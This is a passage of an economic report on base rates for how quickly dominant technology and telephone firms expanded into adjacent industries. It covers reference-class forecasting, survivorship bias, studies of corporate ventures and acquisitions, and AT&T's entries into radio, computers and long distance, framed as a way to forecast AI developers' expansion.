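# Base rates for how fast dominant technology firms expanded into adjacent industries

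## What counts as an expansion, and how its speed is measured

Large technology firms have often expanded into adjacent industries. Microsoft went from operating systems into web browsers and game consoles, Amazon from online retail into cloud computing, and Google from search into phones. AI developers (companies that train frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) may do the same. If one of them enters law, drug discovery or chip design, how likely is it to become important there, and how many years would that take?

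A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. If 30 firms once tried something similar and 12 succeeded, the base rate of success is 40%. The hard part is deciding which cases to count and which dates mark the start and end of each expansion.

### Firms, industries and entries

A firm is dominant if it leads its home market by a wide margin when it starts to expand, like a bakery that sells seven of every ten loaves in a town where the next baker sells one. An adjacent industry shares customers, inputs or technology with the home market. Frozen pizza is adjacent to bread because both need flour and ovens and both are sold to the same grocers. An entry is one attempt by one firm to sell in one new industry. If the bakery tries pizza and ice cream in the same year, that counts as two entries, even if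 nobody buys the ice cream.

Vertical integration means entering the business of one's suppliers or customers. A bakery integrates upstream when it buys a flour mill and downstream when it opens a café. For an AI developer, chip design is upstream because its models run on chips, and legal services are downstream if law firms already pay for those models.

A vertically integrated firm often controls something that its new rivals need. If a bakery that owns a mill refuses to sell flour to other bakers, or sells them only its worst flour, economists call that foreclosure. A government can respond with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds a firm's conduct or limits its lines of business. The bakery might promise to sell flour to everyone at one price. Structural separation is a stricter rule that bars the owner of a platform or network from certain businesses that depend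 on it. For example, a town might forbid the owner of its only mill to run a bakery.

Competition law defines dominance more strictly. The European Court of Justice, in a definition the OECD cites, describes it as economic strength that lets a company prevent effective competition. Authorities usually look at market share first. According to the law firm White & Case, in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) treat dominance as generally unlikely below a 40% share. The economists Nilausen and Li (2025) note that authorities typically treat a share above 50% as first evidence of dominance, but argue that share alone does not show whether a firm can ignore its competitors. The International Competition Network (2018), a forum of competition authorities, wants its members to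 consider at least how easily other firms can enter the market and grow.

For base rates, a firm counts as dominant if it had a wide lead at the start of its expansion, even if no court had found it dominant. A list limited to firms that courts had found dominant would include only firms that regulators had already pursued, so it could not be used to measure how much regulators slow such firms down.

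### The outside view

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky introduced the idea of forecasting from a reference class. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what is known about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author belong to the case, and the usual sales of novels are the base rate. People rely on the case even when they know little about it. They also underestimate how long things take, because a plan can go wrong in many unlikely ways and people don't intuitively add up the small chances. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy, now known as the outside view, was to ask how long such projects usually last before asking what might delay this one.

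Kahneman had learned this first-hand on a team in Israel that set out to write a school curriculum (Flyvbjerg 2006, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*). The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and had no reason to think this team was any better. The team went on regardless and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert was relying on memory, and Kahneman granted in McKinsey Quarterly that the survey was hardly scientific, but it was years closer than the team's own guesses.

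The method has four steps: choose a class of similar cases, find the distribution of their outcomes, place the new case in it, and adjust for how the new case differs. Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned it into a working tool for the British government in 2004. His class for road building was 172 completed projects, of which 40% had cost overruns of 10% or less and 80% had overruns of 32% or less. A planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending on a new road therefore adds 32% to the estimate, which raises a £100 million budget to £132 million.

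Planners can become too optimistic again when they make the adjustment, so Flyvbjerg allowed a smaller addition only to those with evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors did. In an early test in October 2004, the consultants Ove Arup reviewed a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25%, for a total of about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, the promoter needed to add 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. Ove Arup looked for signs of unusually good risk management that might justify a smaller addition, but found none. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) still requires officials to correct their estimates at the outset, by an amount based on how far off earlier forecasts were.

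Kahneman and Tversky had a formula for the adjustment. Start from the class average, then move toward the intuitive estimate, but only by a fraction that reflects how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the intuitions have no predictive value and 1 if they are perfect. Where nobody has kept records, they suggested a rough substitute, which is to estimate how often the forecaster would correctly say which of two cases will come out higher, double that share and subtract one. An editor who picks the better-selling of two manuscripts 80% of the time has a ρ of 0.6. If books of that type sell 4,000 copies on average and the editor expects 12,000, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800.

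The same calculation works for forecasts in years. Suppose entries in some class took eight years on average to become important, and an analyst is convinced that a certain AI developer will need only three. If analysts like this one rank pairs of entries correctly 65% of the time, ρ is about 0.3, and the forecast is 8 − 0.3 × 5, or six and a half years. The analyst's knowledge also barely narrows the range of likely outcomes. Under standard statistical assumptions, the width of the range is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), about 0.95 here, so a range of three to fifteen years would still be more than eleven years wide.

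A forecaster who works this way will almost never predict something unprecedented. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this because anyone who tries to predict the rare exceptions will also predict many that never happen. Flyvbjerg also conceded that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent. This limitation matters more for AI developers the more they differ from earlier firms.

Reference class forecasting has a decent but narrow track record. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found that most comparisons favoured the method over conventional estimates. One study in the review found an advantage only where the past projects closely resembled the new one. Another, of 57 hydropower dams, concluded that the method screened out some worthwhile dams as well as some loss-making ones, and did not improve overall economic performance.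 Nearly all of this evidence concerns construction, and a 2017 review cited in the paper found no statistically validated tests outside engineering. Consultants recommend reference classes for decisions about entering a market, as in McKinsey's *Beating the odds in market entry*, but using the method to forecast corporate expansion is an extrapolation from the tested cases.

### Five dates

"How fast did they expand?" has no single answer until someone fixes a start and a finish. For each entry the record consists of up to five dates:

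- **Commitment:** the decision to enter, or the purchase of a company already in the industry.
- **Launch:** the first sale.
- **Scale:** the first year among the industry's top three suppliers.
- **Break-even:** the first operating profit.
- **Exit:** closure or sale of the business.

In an invented entry, a dominant search company buys a small payroll-software developer in 2010 and rebuilds the product. It makes its first payroll sale in 2012, becomes the third-largest payroll supplier in 2016 and earns its first operating profit from payroll in 2021.

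| Clock starts at | Years to scale (2016) | Years to break-even (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (2010) | 6 | 11 |
| Launch (2012) | 4 | 9 |

The same entry took four years from the product's release to its arrival among the market leaders, but eleven years if the count starts in 2010, when the company began spending money on it.

The time from launch to scale comes closest to measuring how soon a newcomer matters to customers and rivals. The time from commitment is more useful to a regulator who learns of an acquisition on the day it happens. Time to break-even is a poor measure of influence, since a rich parent company can support a loss-making market leader for years, but it does help show whether the entry will last. Reaching scale doesn't always mean dominating an industry, because a firm can rank third with 4% of sales when the market is split among hundreds of suppliers.

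Young businesses often publish annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly rate. A company that sells $10 million worth in December can report $120 million annualized even if its sales for the whole year were $60 million. Ranking a newcomer by annualized revenue and its rivals by actual sales for the year could put the newcomer in the top three a year too soon.

### How the record misleads

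Survivorship bias is the error of counting only the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Suppose ten firms enter an industry. Six reach scale after five years on average, and four close within two years and are forgotten. Someone who studies only the six will correctly report that they took five years on average to reach scale, but may wrongly conclude that entrants generally succeed, when four in ten did not. Kahneman's curriculum expert could have made the same mistake by recalling only the finished projects. The answer "seven to ten years" would have been accurate for those projects but would have omitted the 40% chance of never finishing.

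An entry is censored if it had not yet reached scale when observation stopped, so its full duration is unknown. For example, three of five entries might reach scale after three, four and five years, while the other two are still short of it after eight and ten. Leaving out the unfinished two gives an average of four years. Treating them as if they reached scale on the last day of observation gives six, which is still too low because both will take longer if they reach it at all. The median, the middle value of the five, is more robust because it is five years whatever happens to the two unfinished entries. The Kaplan–Meier calculation, a standard tool of medical statistics, handles mixtures of finished and unfinished cases more generally. An entry that closed before reaching scale is not censored, because its outcome is known, and it counts as a failure.

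The reference class problem is harder, and better data do not remove it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a philosophers' example about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, one of the spectators, is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on all spectators, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the former Boy Scouts. He is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so the narrowest class has no one else from whom to estimate a rate.

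A single expansion can belong to several reference classes. An AI developer that opens a legal service is a software company entering a profession, a supplier moving downstream, and a business with a very large existing customer base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of 10 past entries in the first class reached scale, 6 of 12 in the second, and 3 of 4 in the third. The base rate is then 20%, 50% or 75%, depending on the class chosen, and every count is correct. Narrower classes resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer cases, so chance affects their rates more. Cantarelli and colleagues found this trade-off in multiple studies.

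Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks for a model that makes predictions about thousands of people. If two such models disagree about many individuals, the outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. The problem remains for a single forecast, and forecasting how a few AI developers will enter a few industries is much closer to that case. A forecaster can use several classes at once. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) has a language model estimate a probability for each of several classes, then combine them according to how informative each is. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the three invented rates average 40%. The weights are a judgement, but stating them lets other people dispute them.

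### The twenty-six entries

The reference class for AI developers consists of twenty-six entries into adjacent industries by telephone, software, retail, search and payment firms. Each firm already led its home market when it moved, because the question concerns companies that expand from strength, with money, customers and often a product that others depend on. Each entry was also large enough to leave company filings, court documents or press reports from the time, which are needed to date a commitment or a first profit. The list includes failures, such as Amazon's phone, as well as successes, such as its cloud business.

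With only 26 entries, one more success or failure moves the overall rate by almost four percentage points. The entries are also not independent, because many come from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and whatever made one Microsoft venture succeed or fail may well have affected the next.

Requiring a public record also reintroduces some survivorship bias, because a project that a dominant firm tried for six months and quietly dropped leaves little trace. For example, if 13 of 26 recorded entries reached scale, the rate would be 50%, but including ten unrecorded failures would lower it to 36%.

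## What large samples of companies show about entering new businesses

Researchers have studied samples far larger than twenty-six entries, and the largest covers 163,853 products on Amazon. These samples show roughly how long new businesses lose money, how many their owners keep, and how often a marketplace owner starts competing with its own sellers.

### Years to a first profit

Biggadike (1979), in *The Risky Business of Diversification*, studied 68 ventures that large American companies launched in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and estimated that a new corporate venture needs about eight years to become profitable. On average, the ventures made severe losses for four years. Biggadike expected them to need ten to twelve years to match the return on investment of mature businesses. The main problem was that the ventures spent more than they earned, not that they needed heavy capital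 spending. Biggadike therefore advised companies to enter on a large scale and build market share quickly, so that sales would grow faster than costs.

The sample leaves out early failures. According to the management scholar McGrath (2012), in *Ralph's Inventing Innovation*, all 68 ventures had already survived for some time, and most belonged to makers of industrial goods. McGrath also noted that executives often gave a new business about three years to prove itself. The average venture still had large losses at that point, so impatient owners had probably closed many others before they could be sampled. Eight years is a fair estimate for ventures whose owners were willing to wait.

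The ten-to-twelve-year figure must also be partly a projection. A venture launched in 1971 was only eight years old when the article appeared.

Waldron (1988), in *On the Perils, Pitfalls, and Opportunities of Global Diversification*, applied Biggadike's approach to 97 companies that had started new businesses abroad, and arrived at almost the same answer: seven to eight years. The median results improved steadily:

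| Years since entry | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | −31% | −13% | −3% | 2% | 13% |
| Return on investment | −36% | −17% | −5% | 7% | 21% |

Individual companies varied widely around these medians. Twenty-seven of the 97 made a profit within the first two years, although eight of them later lost money. Companies that entered on a large scale had a median return of −19% in those first two years, against −61% for those that started small. That difference matters for dominant firms, which can usually afford to start big. But the companies classified their own entries as large or small, and they may well have invested more where they expected to do well.

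Waldron found the companies through press reports, sent them questionnaires, and did not claim they represented companies in general. The later columns of the table probably look too good as well, because Waldron followed unsuccessful businesses only until they failed, so the medians for years nine and ten describe the survivors. Because both studies probably err in the same direction, their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

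### How many acquisitions companies keep

Porter, in *From Competitive Advantage to Corporate Strategy* (1987), studied 33 large American companies from 1950 to 1986 to see whether they kept the businesses they entered. Most had sold or closed many more of their acquisitions than they had kept. Porter used this measure because the usual test, the stock market's reaction to a merger, shows only what investors expected on the day.

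According to a summary of the article by the accounting professor Martin, each company entered an average of 80 new industries, or about 2,640 entries in all. Just over 70% of the entries were acquisitions, 22% were start-ups and 8% were joint ventures. The companies later sold or closed over half of the businesses they had bought in new industries, and over 60% of those in entirely new fields. On average, they sold or closed 74% of the acquisitions that were unrelated to their existing businesses.

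Companies are more likely to keep a business they buy in an adjacent industry than one they buy in an unrelated industry, though the chance of keeping an adjacent one may still be no better than 50%. The companies with the best acquisition records also relied more on start-ups and joint ventures.

Divestment is an imperfect sign of failure. Porter recommended that companies sell struggling businesses they had bought and repaired, and such a sale would count against the company in these figures. The averages also don't show how long companies held a business before divesting it, so they can't be converted into a yearly rate. Many of the 33 companies were diversifying during the conglomerate boom of the 1960s and 1970s, when managers bought unrelated businesses more readily than most technology firms do now.

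### Amazon and its own sellers

Amazon can see which products sell well for outside merchants on its marketplace and then start selling the same ones itself. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, measured how often it did so. In June 2013 they sampled 0.5% of the products in each subcategory of electronics, home goods, toys and sports equipment, and found 163,853 that only outside merchants offered. By April 2014, Amazon had begun to sell 4,852 of them, or 3%.

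Amazon picked products that were already selling well. It was more likely to enter where prices were higher, shipping was cheaper and customers were happier. The odds of entry were 25% higher for a product rated above four stars than for one with no ratings. Amazon tended to avoid products whose sellers had to answer many customer questions, presumably because it would have had to answer them itself.

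If Amazon entered 3% of the remaining products every ten months, it would enter about 31% of the original products in ten years. Ten years contain twelve ten-month periods, so the share it hadn't entered would be 0.97¹², or about 69%. The same calculation for one year gives 0.97¹·², or about 96.4%, so the yearly rate is about 3.6%. Multiplying 3.6% by ten would give 36%, which is too high because the rate applies each year only to products Amazon hasn't yet entered.

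The 3% rate that Zhu and Liu measured over ten months probably would not hold for ten years, because Amazon starts selling the most attractive products first. For example, if every ten months Amazon started selling 21% of the remaining products in the most attractive tenth, but only 1% of the remaining products outside it, the overall rate would start at 3%. After ten years, Amazon would sell only about 20% of all the products, because it would have added nearly all the most attractive ones early and the others slowly.

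Many new successful products would appear and push the rate back up. For more than 40% of the products, the original merchant had stopped selling the item by April 2014, with or without competition from Amazon, so a list made in 2013 would be badly out of date well before 2023. The period also included a Christmas season, when Amazon may have added products faster than usual. The two visits would have missed any product that Amazon tried and dropped in between.

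Entry rates also varied widely between types of goods. Amazon entered 7.34% of the products in one subcategory and none in five others, including software and video games. Old contracts may explain part of this variation. Toys "R" Us had the exclusive right to sell toys on Amazon until their partnership collapsed in 2006, so Amazon may still have been catching up in toys years later.

Adding a single toy or lamp is also a much smaller step than entering an industry, because Amazon already had the warehouses, customers and website and needed only a supplier. The 3.6% rate can help a merchant judge whether Amazon will copy a bestseller, but it is very weak evidence of how often Amazon starts something as large as its cloud business.

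### What happens to the sellers

Zhu and Liu also compared products that Amazon had entered with similar products that it had not. The products Amazon had entered sold better, and buyers saved an average of $1.84 on shipping, while prices were about the same. The original merchants were six percentage points more likely to have stopped selling the item. Merchants who had faced Amazon's entry also reduced their total range on the site by about 24% relative to those who had not.

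By contrast, *Can Third-Party Sellers Benefit from a Platform's Entry to the Market?* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that outside merchants on JD.com, a Chinese retailer that also runs a marketplace, could charge more, sell more and earn more after the company started selling similar products. The study used JD.com's sales data for one product category in March 2018. The merchants' prices rose by 1.2% and their sales volumes by 4.8%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Amazon (and Other Platforms) vs. Third-Party Sellers*. This may be because JD.com's arrival drew attention to the product and worked as an endorsement.

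In that month JD.com entered only 18 of nearly 2,300 product spaces, each consisting of an item and its close alternatives. That is too few to establish that its entry caused the gains. The two studies also measured different kinds of entry. Amazon began to sell the identical product, often from the same page, while JD.com sold a similar one, which left the merchant something of its own to offer. Effects could also take longer than a month to appear.

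JD.com's 18 entries give a second estimate of the rate, about 0.8% in a month. If that pace continued, it would be about 9% a year, more than double the figure for Amazon. With so few entries, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 5% to 14% a year, and nobody knows whether March 2018 was a typical month.

### Buying into new categories

Large technology firms often enter a new business by buying a company already in it. *How Do Top Acquirers Compare in Technology Mergers?* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2022) covers 595 purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft from 2010 to 2020, using a commercial database that sorts technology companies into about two dozen broad categories and two hundred narrow ones. A purchase is adjacent if the target shares a broad category with the buyer but is in a different narrow one. For Apple, whose original category was mobile devices, a maker of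 mobile applications would be adjacent, while a data-management company would be unrelated.

The choice of starting point changes the picture completely. Jin and colleagues first compared each target with the buyer's core business in 2010. They then compared it with everything the buyer had entered up to the date of the purchase:

| Target's category | Compared with the 2010 core | Compared with all categories entered so far |
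|---|---|---|
| Same | 5% | 61% |
| Adjacent | 14% | 29% |
| Unrelated | 82% | 10% |

By 2020 the five firms had bought mostly outside their original businesses, but they had usually expanded one step at a time. Jin and colleagues call this an "acquire-adjacent-and-then-expand" strategy, in which a firm buys into a neighbouring category, buys more companies there, and then moves on to the next. Porter had described something similar in older companies, which would buy one business as a beachhead and build on it.

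Part of the pattern is arithmetic. Once a firm has bought companies in a dozen of the two dozen broad categories, few of its later purchases can count as unrelated, whatever its strategy. This effect would be strongest for the five firms because each bought far more companies than most of the others in the study.

The 235 adjacent and unrelated purchases in the last column each took a firm into a narrow category where it had not been before, which makes about 4.3 new categories per firm per year. The rate for 25 other large technology companies was about 1.6. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2023) found in a companion paper, *M&A and Technological Expansion*, that only 13.1% of companies listed on North American stock exchanges bought any technology company in those eleven years.

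A purchase shows that a firm committed to entering a category, but the database does not record whether the firm went on to sell anything there. It also omits businesses that firms built themselves. Because it leaves out divestitures, a firm that left a category a year later still counts as having entered it. Jin and colleagues found that other companies kept buying into a category at the same pace or faster after one of the five had arrived, which suggests that the five firms' purchases did not generally deter rivals.

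### What became of the acquired products

In *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, Bottan and Gautier (2025) counted 347 acquisitions by the same five firms from January 2015 to July 2025. Purchases fell from 153 in 2015–2017 to 47 from 2022 onward. The share that were AI companies rose from 18% to 29% between the same periods, but only because purchases in other fields fell faster. A rate of entry measured in the 2010s may therefore be too high for the 2020s, at least for entry by acquisition. Bottan and Gautier suggest that the firms may have come to prefer established companies or been responding to antitrust concerns.

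They then checked what had happened to 56 AI companies that the five firms bought between 2015 and 2021. Seven of the products were still available under their own names, and three had moved to the buyer's website. The other 46, or 82%, were gone, most without any announcement. *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, published earlier in 2025 by the same economists, put the share of products that disappeared at 61% for acquisitions in all industries. That sample included 29 products whose fate they could not determine. Excluding those raises the share to about 67%, which narrows the gap with the AI products from 21 percentage points to about 15.

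Other counts also show that most acquired products disappear. Gautier and Maitry (2024) found this for purchases from 2015 to 2021 in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation*. For *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days*, the Dutch research group SOMO looked up the websites of 191 acquired companies and found that 67% were no longer available. Some of those sites redirect visitors to the new owner, so the figure overstates the share of businesses that closed. Of 25 companies bought in 2025, five had already stopped some or all of their services when SOMO checked.

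A buyer that discontinues a product has not necessarily left the industry. Bottan and Gautier think the buyers often wanted the technology or the engineers, and the technology can end up in a product with a different name. If a search company buys a small speech-recognition firm, closes its app and builds the technology into its phones, this method counts a failure, even though the buyer may by then be one of the world's largest suppliers of speech recognition. Alternatively, young AI companies may have been more likely to fail whether or not they were bought.

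### Survival, profit and the missing date

Companies keep about half of their acquisitions, and surviving ventures need eight years to make a profit, but these two results can't be multiplied to estimate the share of new businesses that are both alive and profitable after eight years. Most of the entries Porter studied were purchases of existing companies, many of which were presumably profitable when bought, while Biggadike studied ventures in their first years of operation. No single sample tracked both the survival and the profits of all the businesses that a set of companies started.

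The samples support two looser expectations. New businesses that last commonly lose money for more than five years, so early losses are weak evidence about whether a dominant firm's entry will succeed. Acquisitions also often don't last in their original form. Porter's companies often gave up ownership of the businesses they bought, and today's technology firms often discontinue the products they acquire. An acquisition alone is therefore not good evidence that a dominant firm will still be selling the acquired company's product five years later.

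Time to scale is harder, because none of the studies recorded when a newcomer joined the top three suppliers in its industry:

| Study | Firms | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Biggadike; Waldron | Large companies, dominant or not | Profits by year since launch |
| Porter | Large companies, dominant or not | Whether the owner kept the business |
| Zhu and Liu; Deng and colleagues | One marketplace owner each | Whether it started selling a given product |
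| Jin and colleagues | Five technology giants and other buyers | Date and category of each purchase |
| Bottan and Gautier | Five technology giants | Date of each purchase and, for some, the product's fate |

Waldron came closest, with figures on market share in the ninth and tenth years. Companies with a high share by then had a median return on investment of 31%, against 17% for those with a low share. But Waldron grouped companies by market share relative to competitors, which does not give their rank, and let each company define its own market. Few of the companies probably led their home market by a wide margin when they expanded. The studies of Amazon and the other technology giants cover dominant firms, but they follow an expansion only to the first sale or the acquisition, or check only whether a product still exists. Measuring the years from launch to scale for firms like these requires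 dating their expansions one at a time.

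## AT&T and its successors: radio, computers, long distance and media

AT&T ran the Bell System, which carried most American telephone calls until 1984. For much of that time, legal settlements limited which other industries it could enter. It left the telegraph business under a 1913 settlement, and a 1956 consent decree confined it to telecommunications. A second decree, agreed in 1982, allowed it to enter the computer business but split off its local telephone companies and barred them from long distance. In 1996 Congress created a way for those companies to offer long-distance service again.

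SBC, one of the seven regional companies that the breakup created, bought the original AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon descends from two of the other six.

### Radio, 1922–1926

In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T settled an antitrust challenge out of court by promising to sell its controlling interest in the telegraph company Western Union and to let independent telephone companies use its long-distance network. The commitment placed no limit on radio broadcasting, which did not yet exist as a business.

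Early in 1922 AT&T announced a station that would rent airtime to anyone, much as the company rented time on its telephone lines. The station, WEAF in New York, broadcast its first paid advertisement that August. In 1923 AT&T began using its lines to link stations in different cities so that they could share programmes, and it was soon the largest supplier of network radio. Its only real rival was a smaller chain owned by the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). AT&T generally refused to lease telephone lines to RCA, a form of foreclosure, so RCA used telegraph lines, which carried music badly.

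The two companies also fought over patents, and AT&T's managers came to see broadcasting as a poor fit for a telephone company. In July 1926, four years after entering broadcasting, AT&T agreed to sell its stations and network to RCA for about $1 million, even though the business had reached scale. RCA took over in November and made them the core of a new network, NBC, which leased its lines from AT&T.

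### The 1956 decree and Bell's patents

In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, which made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. The Defense Department lobbied on AT&T's behalf, and AT&T kept Western Electric. The 1956 consent decree required AT&T to license all its existing patents for free and barred it from every industry except telecommunications. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had invented the transistor in 1947, but AT&T could not sell computers until the 1980s.

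The patents helped other companies instead. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied how inventors used them. The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, and 58% of the freed patents had their main use outside telecommunications. The economists measured how much new work built on Bell's patents by counting citations to them in other companies' later patents. For the journal version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) compared these counts with those for exactly matched patents that Bell did not own, and credited the decree with any increase in citations to Bell's patents beyond the increase for their matches.

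Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. They valued the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, old companies by only about 6%. The economists checked whether inventors had simply switched from citing other patents to citing Bell's, and found that this did not explain the increase. Total patenting also grew by 25% in fields with freed patents, relative to similar fields without them.

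"How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation: Bell Labs and the 1956 Consent Decree" found no increase in follow-on innovation in telecommunications equipment. Rivals could now use Bell's technology, but Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The decree therefore kept AT&T out of new industries but did not open the telecommunications equipment market to competition. Access to an input such as a patent is of little use to a rival if the dominant firm also controls the customers.

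### Computers, 1984–1996

AT&T accepted the second decree in January 1982, a judge approved it that August, and the breakup took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T gave up local service but kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and gained the right to sell computers. It launched its own minicomputers in 1984, along with a personal computer made by the Italian company Olivetti. Its computer business lost money for the rest of the decade.

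AT&T then bid for NCR, a maker of cash registers, bank machines and business computers. NCR resisted for months before agreeing in May 1991. The case study *September 1991* puts the price at $7.48 billion, 132% above NCR's market value shortly before the bid. To justify that premium, AT&T had to more than double the value of a company in an industry where it had failed for seven years.

Lys and Vincent (1995), in *An Analysis of the Value Destruction in AT&T's Acquisition of NCR*, estimated that the deal cost AT&T's shareholders between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. Part of this loss was the premium paid to NCR's shareholders, but the combined value of the two companies also fell by $1.3 billion to $3.0 billion. AT&T spent at least $50 million, and possibly as much as $500 million, to qualify for an accounting method that raised its reported earnings per share by about 17% but did not change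 its cash flow. Lys and Vincent linked the purchase partly to the decree, under which AT&T had given up its local companies and gained the right to sell computers, so leaving the computer business would have meant admitting that the bargain was bad.

While the bid was pending, Tech Monitor warned that AT&T would waste its shareholders' money if it drove out NCR's managers. NCR's chief executive left soon after the purchase, and by 1993 an AT&T executive was in charge. According to PMI's *The science of the deal*, NCR's executives also realised almost at once that integration was a much larger job than they had expected. NCR was profitable when AT&T bought it but was making heavy losses by 1995. AT&T spun it off on 31 December 1996, at roughly half the purchase price.

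### Long distance, 1999–2003

The 1982 settlement allowed the regional Bell companies to carry calls only within small zones. Calls between zones, including nearly all calls between states, went to AT&T, MCI, Sprint and smaller carriers. Section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 let a Bell company sell long distance to its own local customers, one state at a time, once it had opened its local network in that state to competitors. The company had to pass a 14-point checklist, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days to rule on each application. The FCC also had to give "substantial weight" to the Department of Justice's view, according to the department's *Evaluation Of Section 271 Applications*.

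The FCC rejected all five of the Bell companies' long-distance applications that it decided in 1997 and 1998. It granted its first approval, for New York, in December 1999 and its last, for Arizona, in December 2003. The approved states held 8.5% of the Bell companies' lines at the end of 1999, 28.5% at the end of 2001 and 75.1% at the end of 2002.

These staggered dates make a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition for some groups and not for others. The Bell companies already had the customers, a monthly bill to each of them, and a finished product that everyone understood. They lacked only permission, which arrived on a known day. The FCC (2003) published shares of households by region, based on telephone bills that a survey firm collected:

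| Company and region | Permission | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, Northeast | New York December 1999, other states 2001–02 | 13.0% | 22.4% | 28.4% |
| SBC, Southwest | Texas June 2000, other states 2001 | 2.8% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Verizon, Mid-Atlantic | Pennsylvania September 2001, other states 2002–03 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| BellSouth, Southeast | From May 2002 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
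| SBC, West Coast | California December 2002 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| SBC, Midwest | 2003 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

SBC is the cleanest comparison because it was the main local telephone company in three regions but had permission to sell long distance in only one, the Southwest. Between 2000 and 2002 its long-distance share rose by 21 percentage points there and changed by 0.2 points on the West Coast and in the Midwest. Each regional sample had roughly 3,000 to 6,000 households, so chance could account for only a point or two of the difference.

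Verizon ranked third in long distance in the Northeast in 2000, its first year of sales, and second in 2001. SBC ranked second in the Southwest by 2001, about a year after it started selling in Texas. MCI, which had no local customers to start from, took seven years to raise its share of long-distance carriers' revenue from 4.5% in 1984 to 15.6% in 1991.

The order of approvals was not random, because the Bell companies chose where to apply first and the FCC approved states where local competition was further along. Both may have favoured states where customers were readier to switch. The true effect of permission was therefore probably somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, though selection seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between a change of almost nothing and one of 21 points.

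The national figures, from the same survey, are less dramatic:

| Share of households | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 62.5% | 51.1% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| MCI | 16.0% | 18.0% | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Sprint | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Verizon | – | 4.6% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| SBC | – | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

In December 2002 Verizon announced it had passed Sprint to become the third-largest home long-distance provider, less than three years after its first section 271 approval. The claim was correct, but Verizon had merged in 2000 with GTE, a large local company that had never belonged to the Bell System and didn't need that approval. About half of Verizon's long-distance households in the 2002 sample lived outside the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic, mostly, it seems, in GTE's old territory. Without them Verizon would have had about 4.6% of the country's households, well behind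 Sprint. The regional figures are therefore the better measure of how fast Verizon expanded.

The ranking also depends on whether share is measured by households or revenue. In 2001 Verizon served 6.7% of households but took only 1.5% of long-distance carriers' revenue, partly because more than half of the industry's revenue came from businesses and other non-residential customers. The industry was also shrinking. The average household's monthly spending on long-distance carriers dropped from $21.42 in 1999 to $12.39 in 2002, as prices fell and people made more calls on mobile phones.

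The Bell companies' share of long distance kept growing for years after the last approval. In mid-2005 local telephone companies (mostly Bell companies, by size) were the long-distance carrier on about 49% of their own lines, Converge Digest reported from FCC figures. By the end of 2007 the share was 59%, though this may include customers SBC and Verizon gained by buying AT&T and MCI. The Bell companies gave up local customers in exchange for entry. The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2007) shows that newer local carriers raised their share of lines from 4.3% at the end of 1999 to 16.3% four years later.

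### Film, television and online media, 2015–2022

The two media entries faced no line-of-business ban, and both firms entered through acquisitions. These entries also fit the reference class least well. By 2018 the new AT&T ranked second to Verizon in American wireless service. After buying the satellite company DirecTV in 2015, it was the largest seller of pay television, but only by a small margin.

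In October 2016 AT&T agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of HBO, CNN and the Warner Bros. studio, for about $85 billion. This was upstream integration, because AT&T already sold Time Warner's channels to its television customers. The Justice Department sued to block the purchase and lost, and AT&T took over in June 2018. The acquisition immediately gave AT&T one of the three largest film studios.

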